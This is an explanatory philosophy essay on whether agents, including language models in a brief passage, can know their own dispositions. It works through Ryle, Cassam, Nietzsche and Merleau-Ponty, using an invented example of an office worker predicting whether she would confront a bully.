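# Limits of self-knowledge: can an agent know its own dispositions, and how far can its self-reports be trusted?

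## What would it take to know your own dispositions?

An agent's dispositions are its standing tendencies to notice, feel and act in certain ways. The agent is usually a person, but researchers now also study self-knowledge in language models, the AI systems that produce text. Philosophers have long debated whether an agent can know its own dispositions, mostly by arguing over whether a mind knows itself better than it knows anything else. Psychologists later studied the question by comparing what people say about themselves with what they do. It also matters in practice, because employers, juries and spouses all have to decide how far to trust a statement like "I would never do that".

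A disposition is a standing tendency to respond in a certain way when certain conditions arise, whether or not they ever do. A sugar lump is soluble even if it is never put in water. Suppose Nora, an office worker, believes she would speak up if she saw someone bullying a weaker colleague, but she has not yet seen this happen. She may or may not have that disposition.

When Nora tells a friend about this, she makes a self-report, which is an agent's own statement about its traits, motives or likely behaviour. "I'm no coward" is a self-report, and so is "if my manager humiliated a trainee, I'd say something". The second is also a self-prediction because it names a situation, so other people can check it.

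### Why a toothache is easier to know than a tendency

When Nora says that her tooth hurts, she is reporting something that is happening as she speaks. Her readiness to confront a bully is a disposition, which she can have even when she isn't acting on it. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle built much of his account of the mind on this difference in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued that a skill or a habit is "of the wrong logical type to be seen or unseen", so it is not a hidden event behind the visible ones. A cow, for example, is a ruminant even when it is not chewing. On this view, Nora cannot find her courage by looking inward more carefully, just as a chemist cannot find out that sugar is soluble by looking at it dry.

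Dispositions also differ in how much they cover. *The Concept of Mind* points out that when we call a man a cigarette-smoker, we expect roughly one sort of act from him, but when we call him greedy, we expect a whole range of them. Nora's claimed disposition to speak up against a bully is closer to greed. It covers an open-ended set of situations, which vary in who the bully is, who else is in the room, and what she stands to lose, and she will never meet most of them.

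The claim that Nora speaks up is also vague, so a single failure does not refute it. In Ryle's example, we still say that a man knows French after he has failed to answer a French question while drunk or in a panic. If Nora stays silent once, with a migraine, she may still be someone who speaks up. The evidence has to come from a range of cases. To find out whether a boy can do long division, a teacher wants more than one right answer but would be content with twenty, so long as the sums are varied and new to him. Nora has no such evidence yet, only her confidence, and people can be confident of something while acting as if it were false. Ryle describes a skater who keeps insisting that the ice will bear, but stays at the edge of the pond and calls his children away from the middle.

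### How much of a mind is open to its owner?

René Descartes, the seventeenth-century French philosopher, argued that a person can doubt that he has a body but cannot doubt that he is thinking while he doubts. This and similar arguments led to the view that the mind is transparent to itself. Ryle, who set out to refute this view and described it without much charity, said it treated mental states as phosphorescent. In his description, a person sees his own mental states by the light they give off, while other people must guess at them.

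Even if the picture is right, it gives Nora certainty only about the present contents of her mind. At noon she can be sure she feels brave, but that doesn't make her certain how she will behave at three o'clock in front of a furious manager. Someone could fully accept the Cartesian view of pains and passing thoughts and still think that people are poor judges of their own characters.

Ryle thought we learn our own dispositions much as we learn other people's, by noticing what we do and say. "The sorts of things that I can find out about myself", he wrote, are the same as those he could find out about others, and the methods are much the same too. The evidence available is different. *The Concept of Mind* gives the example of a teacher who works out that a pupil is lazy by following his work, listening to his excuses and comparing him with other pupils. If the pupil tries to work this out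 about himself, he has more evidence in some respects, since he hears his own silent soliloquies and is always present when he makes an excuse. But he is a bad judge of how he compares with the others, because he is examining himself, and he cannot see his own face while he answers.

Ryle did not deny that people usually know what they are doing at the moment. He also had an explanation for why some remarks about oneself seem beyond challenge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* sets out his treatment of "avowals", such as a gloomy "I feel depressed". Whoever says this is moping aloud, which is one of the things depressed people do, and "how do you know?" would be a silly reply. Nora's "I'd say something!" may be like that. If she says it hotly, over a story about somebody else's office, she is being indignant, and nobody will ask for her evidence. The price is that the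 remark then has no special authority as a forecast. (If she is announcing a decision the case is different again, because deciding to do a thing can be a way of knowing that one will.)

In *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2015), the philosopher Quassim Cassam argues that his colleagues have focused on the wrong examples. They write about what he calls trivial self-knowledge, such as knowing that you believe you are wearing socks, which is easy to get and which few people want. People do want "substantial" self-knowledge, which includes knowledge of their character traits, aptitudes and deepest values, according to a summary of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Nora's belief about bullies is a clear example. It could be wrong, it is tied to how she likes to see herself, and she would have to work to find out whether it is true.

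Ryle could agree with this much, but he and Cassam disagree about the evidence. In *Knowing Yourself*, a draft chapter of the book, Cassam describes a man called Woody who folds his clothes carefully, keeps a spotless desk and quarrels with his teenagers about their bedrooms. Woody also spends a great deal of time at work labelling files, which either fastidiousness or fear of his boss could explain. But when he pictures the bedrooms, he feels dismay and irritation. From such "internal promptings" he can infer that he cares about tidiness, and from that, with other evidence of the same sort, that he is fastidious. His friends don't have the evidence of these promptings unless he tells them. Either of his inferences could still be wrong.

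This method improves on observing oneself as an outsider would, but it works better for Woody than for Nora. Nora can picture the manager shouting and notice that she is angry, which is decent evidence that she cares about bullying. But her anger doesn't show whether she would speak up, because in the real meeting it would have to compete with fear, and she is not afraid now.

Cassam takes up a harsher worry in the same chapter. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, people were told to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks. As Cassam recounts it, all of them went to at least 300 volts and 65 per cent went to the maximum of 450, whatever their individual characters. The philosopher Gilbert Harman concludes from such work that we have no reason to believe in character traits as people ordinarily think of them. Cassam answers that one extreme set-up cannot show that character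 explains nothing, which seems right. The experiment is also compatible with people having dispositions, since obeying a man in authority is itself a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. But it suggests that a disposition can depend on details of the situation, such as who is giving the orders, and Nora may leave out just these details when she imagines the scene.

Colin McGinn, in *Character and Consciousness*, rejects this pessimism and holds that people in general know quite well what kind of person they are. His example is his own impatience. He feels it all the time rather than inferring it from his conduct, and he hides it behind a look of calm because it is unattractive. He argues that people routinely conceal their faults and could not do so if they were unaware of them.

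The argument from concealment shows that people know about some of their traits, since someone who hides his envy must have some idea that he is envious. But it applies only to traits people know about, because nobody hides a trait he is unaware of. A man could conceal four faults expertly and be unaware of a fifth. Impatience is also an unusually favourable example, because it has a feeling of its own and every slow queue sets it off. An impatient man of sixty has had thousands of reminders, while Nora has had none.

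McGinn also denies that traits are dispositions. On his view, calling someone brave is more like calling a bridge sturdy than saying what she would do in particular circumstances. If he is right, Nora may know that she is brave and still not know whether she would speak up when the time came.

### What "privileged access" has to mean

Much of this dispute is about privileged access, a phrase with more than one meaning. Philosophers often use it to mean a way of knowing one's own mind that differs from the way others know it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a paper on language models, explains this meaning using hunger as an example. Woody has privileged access in this sense because his friends cannot feel his irritation, but beliefs formed this way can still be false.

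Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. To count as introspection, a process must be more reliable than any that a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature, wakes him and shows him the thermometer. The man correctly reports that he has a fever, but anybody in the room could have learned this the same way. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) contrasts this standard with an easier test from earlier work, in which a model only had to predict itself better than one other model given the same prompt. A model could pass that test even if a cleverer outsider would have predicted it just as well.

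In the strict sense, which is the useful one for dispositions, privileged access is a way of knowing about oneself that is more reliable than what an outsider could manage with the same information and effort. Ryle's pupil has heard more of his own excuses than his teacher has, but that only gives him more evidence. If he wrote them all down and gave the teacher the notebook, the teacher might well judge him as accurately as he judges himself. The pupil would have privileged access only if his own judgment were still more reliable after the teacher had read the notebook. The same goes for Woody's irritation, which an outsider could also use as evidence once Woody had described it.

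### Three ways to be wrong

Suppose managers do begin to bully people in front of Nora, and time after time she looks at her notes and says nothing. Her friend remembers what Nora had said before. What went wrong?

She may have believed what she told her friend and been wrong about herself. She may have known that she would keep quiet and said otherwise because it made her sound better. Or she may have changed. She would have confronted a bully on the day she spoke, but since then she has taken on a mortgage and watched two outspoken colleagues lose their jobs. In that case, what she said about herself was true when she said it, and only her prediction was wrong.

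These cases look the same to the friend, who sees only Nora's silence, but they call for different remedies. If Nora is ignorant, pressing her to be honest is useless, because she is already being honest and lacks only the evidence. If she is misleading her friend, she has the evidence and the friend needs a way to get it. Ryle suggests exposing hypocrites by seeing how a man acts when he learns that the cause he professes to love will cost him half his fortune. If Nora has changed, the friend should have asked again nearer the time.

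The line between ignorance and deceit is not always sharp. Ryle, discussing Freud, mentions people who do not recognise their own jealousy and, in a certain way, *will* not. Someone who deliberately avoids finding out whether she is a coward is not quite lying when she calls herself brave.

### Scoring a self-prediction

Staying silent once proves little, so a fair test needs several situations. Suppose each of the five below comes up ten times. Nora predicts beforehand how many of those times she would speak up, and an observer then counts how often she does. The numbers are invented.

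| Situation | Nora's prediction | What she does | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guest mocks another guest at her own dinner table | 10 | 7 | +3 |
| A colleague of her own rank belittles a trainee | 9 | 5 | +4 |
| A client insults the receptionist | 8 | 4 | +4 |
| Her manager humiliates a junior colleague in a meeting | 7 | 3 | +4 |
| The head of the firm does the same, with redundancies due | 6 | 1 | +5 |

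Nora has the order right. She knows that she is boldest at home and most timid in front of the head of the firm. The usual measure of how well she judges herself is the correlation, written r, a number from -1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures rise and fall together, with 0 for no linear relation. To calculate it, we take each prediction's distance from the average prediction, which is 8, and each result's distance from the average result, which is 4. We multiply the two distances in each row and add up the products, which gives 14. We then divide by the square root of 10 × 20, where 10 and 20 are the sums of the squared distances in the two columns. The result is about 0.99, a nearly perfect correlation.

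She also errs in her own favour in every row. Her average error, or bias, is +4 occasions in ten, and she expects to speak up twice as often as she does. The correlation doesn't reflect this bias, because it compares each set of numbers with its own average, which removes any error that all the rows share. If Nora had instead answered 4, 5, 2, 5 and 4, her bias and correlation would both be zero. Her answers would be right on average but wouldn't help show in which situations she speaks up more often.

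Which measure matters depends on what the listener wants to know. A friend wondering where Nora is most likely to stand up for someone can take her answers as they are. A trainee who is counting on her in Thursday's meeting needs to know about the bias. If the bias is steady, the trainee can correct for it, and subtracting four from each of Nora's answers gives a number within one of the true figure every time. According to the British magazine The Psychologist, psychologists do find errors in this flattering direction, such as people overestimating how often they will vote or buy a flower for charity.

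Real studies rarely have ten repeats. More often each row of the table is a different person, and a high correlation then means that people who call themselves bolder than others tend to be bolder, even if none of them is as bold as he says.

To test for privileged access, we need to compare these figures with those for another person's predictions about Nora. Suppose a friend who knows everything Nora knows about the five situations, and has heard how she feels about each, predicts 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2. The friend's correlation is also 0.99, and the bias is only +0.2. Nora would then know a good deal about her own dispositions, but the trainee would still get better predictions by asking the friend.

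## Why did Nietzsche think our drives are hidden from us?

Friedrich Nietzsche, the nineteenth-century German philosopher, thought that people know very little about what motivates them, and that more careful introspection would not help much. He distrusted even the kind of full record that Ryle's lazy pupil had of his own excuses, because the tendencies a person is trying to discover have already affected what he noticed and how it struck him.

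Nietzsche's main discussion is in *Daybreak* (1881), published in English in 1911 as *The Dawn of Day*. He holds that even a man who has gone far in self-knowledge can scarcely name the more common drives in himself, and knows nothing about what feeds them. For Nietzsche, a drive is a lasting tendency towards a kind of activity. It affects a person's perspective, which is how the world looks to him, including what he notices and what seems worth doing.

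### What a drive does

In *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology*, Paul Katsafanas (2013) explains how this might work, starting from a distinction he takes from Freud. Every drive has an aim, which is the kind of activity it tends towards, and an object, which is whatever that activity happens to be directed at. The aim of an aggressive drive is aggressive activity, but its object may be almost anyone, such as a referee one week and a brother-in-law the next.

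Unlike ordinary desires, drives are not satisfied by reaching their object. A thirsty man stops wanting water after he drinks a glass, but an aggressive man who wins his argument with the referee still wants arguments. Katsafanas (2016), in *Nietzsche's Account of Self-Conscious Agency*, adds that on Nietzsche's view he is likely to want them more. Drives also don't need an external trigger. A person can become hungry in a room with no food, or aggressive when nobody has given offence.

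In Katsafanas's example, a customer walks into a shop with his aggressive drive already active, and the cashier is distracted. He sees her distraction as a personal snub, so a rude remark seems to him what she deserves. The drive moves him by changing what he sees as worth doing, not by giving him a raw urge to be rude for which he then seeks an excuse.

He has now made two mistakes about himself. He thinks he was rude because she snubbed him, but he took it as a snub because of the drive. He also thinks that putting her in her place will settle the matter, but on the way home he will get angry at a driver who pulls out in front of him. If a friend asks whether he is aggressive, he will say that he is a patient man whom people keep provoking, and he will have plenty of examples. He is sincere, and more such examples would only make him surer.

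Not every disposition is a drive. Katsafanas mentions someone who forgets his keys every morning. This tendency is stable, but it doesn't make anything look tempting or insulting, and he can discover it by counting how often he forgets. Nietzsche's arguments apply instead to tendencies such as aggression, jealousy and pity, which are closer to what people have in mind when they wonder about their own characters.

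Writers on instinct had described this kind of ignorance before Nietzsche. Katsafanas recounts their fascination with a solitary wasp that stores grubs beside its eggs and dies before the eggs hatch. The wasp may be aware of collecting grubs, but it can't know that they are food for young it will never see. Arthur Schopenhauer, the philosopher who most influenced the young Nietzsche, saw the same pattern in people in love. On his account, the lover believes that this one woman will make him happier than any other could, and the reproductive drive works through this belief to make him reproduce, which he may not want to do. Although he plans, deliberates and thinks of nothing else, he is wrong about the purpose of his pursuit.

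### Why looking inward does not reveal them

In section 116 of *Daybreak*, Nietzsche calls the belief that we know how human action comes about the oldest of illusions. He thinks even Socrates and Plato shared it when they held that right knowledge must lead to right action, although everyone sees daily that it doesn't. He concludes that "all acts are essentially unknown to us".

Nietzsche's claim that our drives are hidden from us could mean only that we don't notice every detail of what we do, as a good pianist doesn't attend to her fingers but still knows she is playing the piano. It could also mean that we are often wrong about our motives, which Kant had already said. Katsafanas takes the claim to be that a person can attend fully to what he is doing and still not know why it seems worth doing. Section 116 does little to support this, because the gap between knowing what is right and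 doing it shows only that knowledge is not enough to make us act.

The section just before it, 115, has one about words:

1. We observe our inner states closely only where we have words for them.
2. We have words only for extreme states, such as anger, love, pity and pain.
3. The milder states, which are active all the time, do more to form our characters.
4. So we judge ourselves by our outbursts and miss most of what makes us what we are.

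The second premise is false as stated. English has words for mild states, such as "irked", "wistful" and "peckish", and a novelist can describe a mild mood that has no name. Nietzsche partly anticipates this objection by suggesting that even the mildest pleasure we notice, in eating or in hearing a sound, may be an outburst compared with what goes on below it, but he then needs some other reason to believe that these quieter states exist.

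The argument is more convincing as a warning about sampling. When Nora asks herself whether she is brave, she remembers the two or three times she was furious at some injustice, but not the hundreds of times she let a remark pass because contradicting people is tiresome. The times she let a remark pass are a better guide to what she will do in Thursday's meeting.

*On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887) opens with a simpler explanation, that we are unknown to ourselves because we have never looked for ourselves. Nietzsche says that people who seek knowledge are always busy with something else, like a man so lost in thought that he hears the clock strike noon, wonders what it struck, and then miscounts. Paying attention would solve this problem. The next two arguments are more serious because they concern what happens when we do pay attention.

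Section 119 of *Daybreak* describes a sleeper who feels the bedclothes and hears the church bells, and makes different dreams out of them on different nights.

1. A sleeper's sensations are much the same every night, but his dreams differ.
2. They differ because a different drive is active each night and shapes how he interprets the sensations.
3. Drives shape waking experience in the same way, though less freely.
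4. Neither the dreamer nor the waking man notices this happening. He sees only the result.
5. So a waking man takes for a plain fact about the world what is partly the work of his own drives.

The first two premises are guesswork, but the argument doesn't need them, because Nietzsche also gives an example from waking life. Someone in the street laughs at a man walking by. One man would shake it off, another would try to pick a quarrel, another would check his clothes, and another would be pleased to have added a little mirth to the world. Since the laughter is the same each time, the different reactions must come from the men themselves.

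This is convincing, but it also suggests that we can learn something about our drives by comparing our reactions with other people's. If the four men did this, each would learn that the laughter had not forced his reaction on him. He could not have learned this from the moment alone, because he experienced the laughter itself as offensive or funny.

The same section ends with an anecdote that bears on self-prediction. One morning at eleven a man collapsed in front of Nietzsche, who helped him up, felt neither fear nor pity, and calmly walked on. Had someone told him about it the evening before, he says, he would have lain awake in agony and might have fallen down too, because all his drives would have had time to work on the event. Predicting what one would do usually involves imagining it, and if Nietzsche is right, an imagined event is more like a dream than the real one is. So when Nora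 pictures herself in front of the shouting manager, her drives have a good deal of freedom that they won't have when it really happens.

The third argument comes from section 109, which is about how to master an unruly drive. Suppose a man resolves to get the better of his temper. He may feel that his reason is now in charge, but Nietzsche says, in the line that Katsafanas quotes, that his intellect is "only the blind instrument of another drive". Spelled out, the argument seems to be this:

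1. To step back and judge one of his drives, a man has to care about something that it threatens.
2. What he cares about depends on his other drives.
3. So he judges the one drive under the influence of another, which he is not examining at the time.
4. So reflection never gives him a view of himself from outside all his drives.

A desire can keep influencing a person even while she reflects on it. Katsafanas argues this against a view he finds in Locke and Kant, that reflecting on a desire suspends its influence and lets us weigh it fairly. He adapts a story of Iris Murdoch's about a woman who dislikes her son's wife. The woman asks herself whether the dislike is justified and concludes that it is, because the girl is vulgar and juvenile. But she sees the girl as vulgar partly because she is jealous of her, so she is checking her dislike against evidence that comes partly from her jealousy.

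This is the best of the four arguments, and it needs no theory of dreams or language, but it proves less than it seems to. In Murdoch's own version, the woman comes to suspect that she is snobbish and jealous, looks again, and finds the girl refreshingly simple, although the girl's behaviour has not changed. Some drive goes unexamined at any moment, but it need not be the same one every time, and whether an agent could eventually examine them all is a separate question. A rival motive can also improve the examination, as when a woman's pride in being fair gives her a reason to notice that she has been spiteful.

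In section 129, Nietzsche applies a similar picture to decisions. Someone deciding what to do compares the likely consequences and supposes that the best of them will be his motive. When he acts, other things also influence him, such as habit, love of comfort, a passing whim, his physical state, or a little encouragement from a person he fears. He learns what he does but not which motive decided it. A week in advance, Nora can weigh the arguments for speaking up, but not the manager's glance or a bad night's sleep, because they haven't happened yet. Her friend can't weigh them either, but he may be less inclined to think that the arguments will decide what she does.

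The last argument is in section 354 of *The Gay Science*, in a part of the book that Nietzsche added in 1887.

1. Human beings became conscious of their own states because they were weak and endangered and had to tell one another what they needed.
2. People can communicate only in signs that they share, and shared signs stand for what many people have in common.
3. Each person's actions are individual through and through.
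4. So what a person becomes conscious of in himself is what he has in common with everybody else.

Riccardi, in *Inner opacity. Nietzsche on Introspection and Agency*, points out that "consciousness" here has to mean something like self-consciousness, since a cat can see or smell a sausage without words. Even so, the first premise is speculative history, and the second supports a weaker conclusion than Nietzsche wants, because people can combine general words into a description, such as "the tall dentist who lives above the bakery", that may fit exactly one man.

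The argument is also weaker against dispositions than against actions, because a disposition covers many occasions and general terms are well suited to describing what those occasions have in common. Even if no two of Nora's silences are alike, "goes quiet" and "angry superiors" are precise enough terms if she wants to know whether she goes quiet in front of angry superiors. They leave out what her silences are like from the inside, but that matters less for her question.

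### Reading ourselves with tools made for other people

Mattia Riccardi finds a single view in these passages, which he calls inner opacity. On Riccardi's reading, Nietzsche denies that we are directly aware of any of our own mental states. Even philosophers who doubt what we know about the outer world usually accept that we are directly aware of some. On this view, we learn psychological words from the people around us, and with them a rough theory of what causes what, such as that a man who taps on his desk is nervous, or that a man who goes to the fridge for a beer wanted one. The words and the theory developed to help people understand one another. We then apply them to ourselves, and what we call introspection is largely the result.

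Riccardi finds an early version of this in section 26 of *Daybreak*, where Nietzsche says that an animal notices its effect on other animals and learns from this to look back at itself. An obvious objection is that a dog surely doesn't have to understand other dogs to know that its leg hurts. Riccardi grants that an animal can be aware of pain without understanding others, but he doesn't count this as self-knowledge in the full sense. That seems a fair reply, since pain was never the hard case and the claim about knowing one's own character still stands.

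Ryle didn't mind that we understand ourselves by the same methods we use on other people, because he thought those methods worked. Nietzsche, as Riccardi reads him, thinks they work badly on everyone. If Nietzsche is right, Nora has no privileged access to her dispositions, but her friend doesn't necessarily know them better, since he uses the same poor methods.

Riccardi admits that a poor vocabulary would not be enough to make us opaque to ourselves, but he thinks our drives make a stronger case. A man who gets up to fetch a beer from the fridge is aware of a simple desire for a beer, and he takes that desire to be the cause of his getting up. On Nietzsche's view, the desire results from a conflict among many drives, and the man is unaware of that conflict.

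Riccardi also suggests that shared psychological words make people alike more than they explain them. At the end of section 115 of *Daybreak*, Nietzsche says that our opinion of ourselves is wrong but that, once we hold it, it helps to form our character. For example, a man who has told people for years that he is outspoken may become so.

Riccardi and Katsafanas agree that mental states take on the form of language when they become conscious. But Riccardi allows that unconscious states can involve concepts, and Katsafanas denies it. If Riccardi is right, the customer may already have classed the cashier as insolent before he is aware of any snub. If Katsafanas is right, nothing in him is that definite yet, and he arrives at "she was insolent" only as he becomes aware of the snub.

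This affects what an honest report could achieve. In the first case, a good question may bring out a thought that was already there, while in the second, asking the question partly creates the thought. Section 354 of *The Gay Science* doesn't settle the matter. Nietzsche says there that we think all the time without knowing it, which fits Riccardi's reading, but also that becoming conscious of something falsifies it, which fits Katsafanas's reading at least as well as Riccardi's.

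Riccardi and Katsafanas also disagree about whether conscious thoughts affect what we do. Riccardi leans towards saying they don't, or not in the way we suppose. Katsafanas answers that unconscious causes can be powerful without being the only ones. He adds that drives work through what a person consciously sees. He also argues that Nietzsche often says conscious interpretations change people, as when priests alter how the sick and unhappy feel by telling them what their suffering means.

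Katsafanas has the stronger case here, at least for *Daybreak*. In section 129, Nietzsche counts the consequences a person has calculated as one of several motives that compete to determine what he does. If that is right, Nora's resolve to speak up will have some influence on what she does on Thursday, and her telling us about it is some evidence of what she will do.

### How could Nietzsche know about drives?

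Nietzsche claimed to know a great deal about drives, including those of Richard Wagner and the early Christians. If people can't see their own drives, how did he find out about anyone's?

Nietzsche can answer that his arguments are against introspection and that he used other methods. We can call what these methods provide indirect self-knowledge, meaning knowledge of oneself inferred from behaviour, records, other people or general theory. The most important of his methods is history. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche*, he held that we can understand human psychology indirectly, through what drives such as sexuality and aggression have turned into over time.

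Much of the *Genealogy* is history of this kind. In one passage that Katsafanas discusses, Nietzsche says people unable to take revenge came to describe themselves as not wanting it, and even as forgiving. Someone who has read this can ask, the next time he feels forgiving, whether he could have done anything else. He can't answer this from Nietzsche's history, which may be wrong, but he probably wouldn't have thought of the question by looking inward.

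In an early essay on Schopenhauer, Nietzsche says that a young person who wants to know who she is should list the things she has truly loved so far and look for a pattern in them. Nora could do the same with the times she did or didn't speak up, and would probably learn more from that than from asking herself whether she is brave.

Nietzsche also looked for signs in the body. He was ill for much of his adult life, and in section 114 of *Daybreak* he says that severe pain strips things, even the sufferer's own life, of the charm they have for a healthy person. He doesn't think this makes the sufferer neutral, because pride drives the sick man to resist the pessimism that pain encourages. When the man begins to recover, he calls that pride another illness. Pain replaces one perspective with another, and the sufferer learns something by comparing the two.

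In later writings Nietzsche treats thoughts as symptoms. Katsafanas quotes a notebook entry in which Nietzsche describes each new thought as a sign that the balance of power among the drives has shifted. But a symptom is useful only to someone who knows what it is a symptom of, and Nietzsche seldom explains how he knows that.

His third method is in section 12 of the *Genealogy*'s third essay. He writes that all seeing is from some perspective, but that the more feelings we bring to a thing, the more complete our idea of it will be. The mother-in-law in Murdoch's example does this when she looks at the girl first with jealousy and then with goodwill. Nora could think about Thursday's meeting when she is indignant, again when she is tired, and again just after the manager has been unpleasant to her. This method uses her drives to correct one another without taking her outside them, so it is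 compatible with the argument of section 109. It is the most promising of the three, but she can't feel afraid at will, and fear is the perspective she most needs.

### Did Nietzsche have a theory of drives?

In *Against Nietzsche's 'Theory' of the Drives*, Stern (2015) says he knows of no explanation, by Nietzsche or his commentators, of how Nietzsche can describe other people's drives in detail if drives are largely unconscious, unknowable and badly named.

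Indirect evidence answers part of this, because it lets an observer tell that the customer is aggressive, whatever the customer says. But Nietzsche also makes much finer claims, for example that the Greeks and the Christians had different names for the same drive. His own arguments count against these claims. If our words fit only extreme states, an observer's names for drives are no better than anyone else's. Stern compares them to an idea of an iceberg formed from its tip. And if drives colour what we see, they also coloured what Nietzsche saw in Wagner, about whom he had very strong feelings.

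Stern's larger complaint is that Nietzsche never settles what a drive is. Nietzsche applies the word to anger, hope, stubbornness, doubting, and a liking for gentle sunlight and little talking. Commentators like to use hunger as the typical drive, but Stern finds that Nietzsche calls it a drive only once in the published works, and says there that it is unusual. In different places, Nietzsche treats revenge as a drive, a passing emotion, and the result of an emotion.

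It is also unclear how drives relate to conscious decisions. Stern finds four answers in Nietzsche, each with different consequences for Nora's resolution to speak up. In some passages, such as section 129, drives may overrule a decision, so her resolution can affect what she does, but not always. In others, drives manipulate the decision, so she should ask why speaking up looked so attractive when she resolved to do it. In *Twilight of the Idols* (1889), Nietzsche says that the will moves nothing, so her resolution would have no effect. Elsewhere he says that thinking is nothing but drives in relation to one another, so her resolution would not be something separate for the drives to overrule.

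Stern objects that Katsafanas finds a consistent view in Nietzsche only by setting aside the strongest passages, which Nietzsche published and argued for. This is a fair criticism of Katsafanas's reading of Nietzsche. It is a weaker objection to his view as an account of people, which could be right even if Nietzsche didn't hold it consistently.

*Drives as Inverted Forms* (2024), a reply to Stern, argues that Nietzsche's model of the mind corrects Socrates's and is better justified. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Stern's 2015 objection that Nietzsche has no single model to compare. Stern prefers to read Nietzsche as an experimenter who uses whatever ideas are available to attack the Socratic picture, in which we weigh our options, do what we think best and can say afterwards why we did it.

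On this reading, each argument has to be judged separately, and the case of the customer depends only on a lasting tendency that affects how other people look to him, not on a theory of drives. Whether he calls that tendency a drive, an emotion or a bad habit, he will go on thinking he is patient as long as he judges himself by the provocations he remembers.

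## Why did Merleau-Ponty think we cannot look directly at what we look from?

Maurice Merleau-Ponty (1908–1961) agreed with Nietzsche that a person's view of things leaves out whatever shapes it, but he started from the experience of having a body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Maurice Merleau-Ponty* calls him the leading academic proponent of existentialism and phenomenology in post-war France. Phenomenologists try to describe experience as people live it, before any scientific explanation, and existentialists held that people become what they are through what they choose and do. Nietzsche mostly describes people who misread themselves, while Merleau-Ponty also describes people who come to understand themselves correctly, though late and indirectly.

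### The body we look with

In *Phenomenology of Perception*, Merleau-Ponty (1945) argues that we cannot observe our own body as we observe other things, because we observe them by moving it. From his window he sees only the tower of a church, but he could go outside and walk round the church to see the rest. His body moves with him, so it always appears to him from the same angle. To observe it as he observes the church, he would need a second body to walk round the first, and he could not observe that one.

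A mirror doesn't solve the problem, because the reflection moves whenever he does, so he can't keep it still while he looks at it from different sides. The eyes he sees there are also those of a man inspecting a mirror. Touch doesn't solve it either. His left hand can feel his right hand while the right hand explores something, but it feels only bone, muscle and flesh, not the exploring. If he presses his hands together, they can take turns touching and being touched, but neither does both at once.

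Merleau-Ponty knows that a surgeon could examine his eyes, and he knows from biology that he has a retina like everyone else's. But this is knowledge of his body as one object among others, not as the place from which he sees them.

This point is narrow, and it doesn't imply that people can't find out their own height. It applies to character only if we look at things with our habits much as we do with our eyes.

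### How habits change what we see

Merleau-Ponty argues that we look at things from our bodily habits, and one of his examples is the phantom limb. A man who has lost an arm may go on feeling it. Merleau-Ponty says that the body has two layers, the habitual body and the body as it is now. The man's habits still include gripping and turning, so a jar still looks to him like something to open with the hand he no longer has. These habits shape how the jar looks without his first consulting a belief that he has two arms.

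Merleau-Ponty thinks something similar happens with a person's history. Someone begins a love affair or a career, meets an obstacle, and can neither get past it nor give up. Years later he has new acquaintances and new feelings, but he still meets them as the person who was stuck. That past remains "hidden behind our gaze", in Merleau-Ponty's phrase, and he doesn't experience it as a memory from a particular time.

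The usual name for this process is sedimentation, the settling of past choices and experience into habits that guide action without thought. Merleau-Ponty gives the example of his own flat, where he knows without working it out that the way to the bathroom goes past the bedroom. Similarly, when he chats with an old friend, each remark draws on what they know of each other, without either of them recalling an earlier conversation. He warns against picturing sediment as a dead layer at the bottom of the mind, because what we have acquired stays alive only while we keep using it. When we are tired, it can shrink to one or two obsessive ideas.

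Settled habits make some things stand out and others fade. In *Existential Selfhood in Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Perception*, B. Scot Rousse calls the pull or push a thing exerts on someone a "solicitation" and traces solicitations to several sources. Some come from having a human body, which makes a mountain look large to us whether or not we mean to climb it. Others come from the society we grew up in, which settles what sorts of life seem open to us. The rest come from our own attachments and past decisions and differ from person to person.

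Suppose Nora has spent fifteen years in offices where people who contradicted managers came to regret it. When her manager starts shouting at a trainee, the papers in front of her look as if they need reading, though she doesn't think back over those years. If someone asks her later why she kept quiet, she says she was tired.

Merleau-Ponty discusses almost exactly this excuse. A man thinks he fell silent because he was tired, but his silence also expresses a lack of interest, and so he is taking a position on what is going on. Merleau-Ponty goes further and says that every word and gesture has meaning, which is hard to believe, since some yawns may mean nothing. But Nora could still test her excuse by asking herself whether she is just as tired when the meeting turns to the holiday rota.

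### Why reflection never catches up

Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, recommended a method for uncovering such habits through reflection, which he called the reduction. We temporarily stop taking the everyday world for granted so that we can notice how we had been taking it. Merleau-Ponty thought this worth doing, but he said that its most important lesson is "the impossibility of a complete reduction".

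Merleau-Ponty argues that reflection always begins from an experience that was already under way. Reflection is also a new event in the life it examines, and changes that life a little. And it takes time, during which the person goes on living. A mind outside the world and time would have none of these difficulties, but nobody has such a mind. In a working note for *The Visible and the Invisible* (1964), which he left unfinished at his death, he adds that anyone who describes wordless experience has to use words, so what they end up with is no longer wordless.

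These arguments give good reason to think that reflection is never finished, but not that it is usually wrong. Someone who writes up the minutes of a meeting also works after the event, puts it into words and adds one more event to the office's history, yet the minutes can still be right about who spoke. The important question for Nora is how much a late and partial reflection can get right, and Merleau-Ponty's best evidence on this is the case of a man who discovers that he is in love.

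### The man who was already in love

Rousse suspects that the example comes from Proust, so he calls the man Marcel and the woman Albertine. Marcel has been seeing Albertine for some time. He has been impatient for each meeting, bored in the hours before it and happy as it came near. One day he realises that he loves her and can no longer imagine his life without her. He had noticed the impatience, boredom and happiness when he felt them, but he had not connected them.

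On Merleau-Ponty's account, Marcel's love was the way his thoughts and actions had turned towards Albertine. Marcel has now noticed that turn, rather than found a finished feeling hidden inside him. Merleau-Ponty calls this making explicit the "immanent sense" of one's behaviour, meaning a pattern already in it. He compares the pattern to a melody, whose first notes lead us to expect others. He thinks introspection, so far as it works at all, consists of making such patterns explicit.

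Ryle would have liked most of that account, since Marcel learns about himself from what he has been doing. But Marcel's evidence, like Woody's, also includes how things looked to him, such as how empty the days without Albertine seemed. Although all the facts were available to him, a friend who has heard him mention her repeatedly over dinner may still reach the conclusion first.

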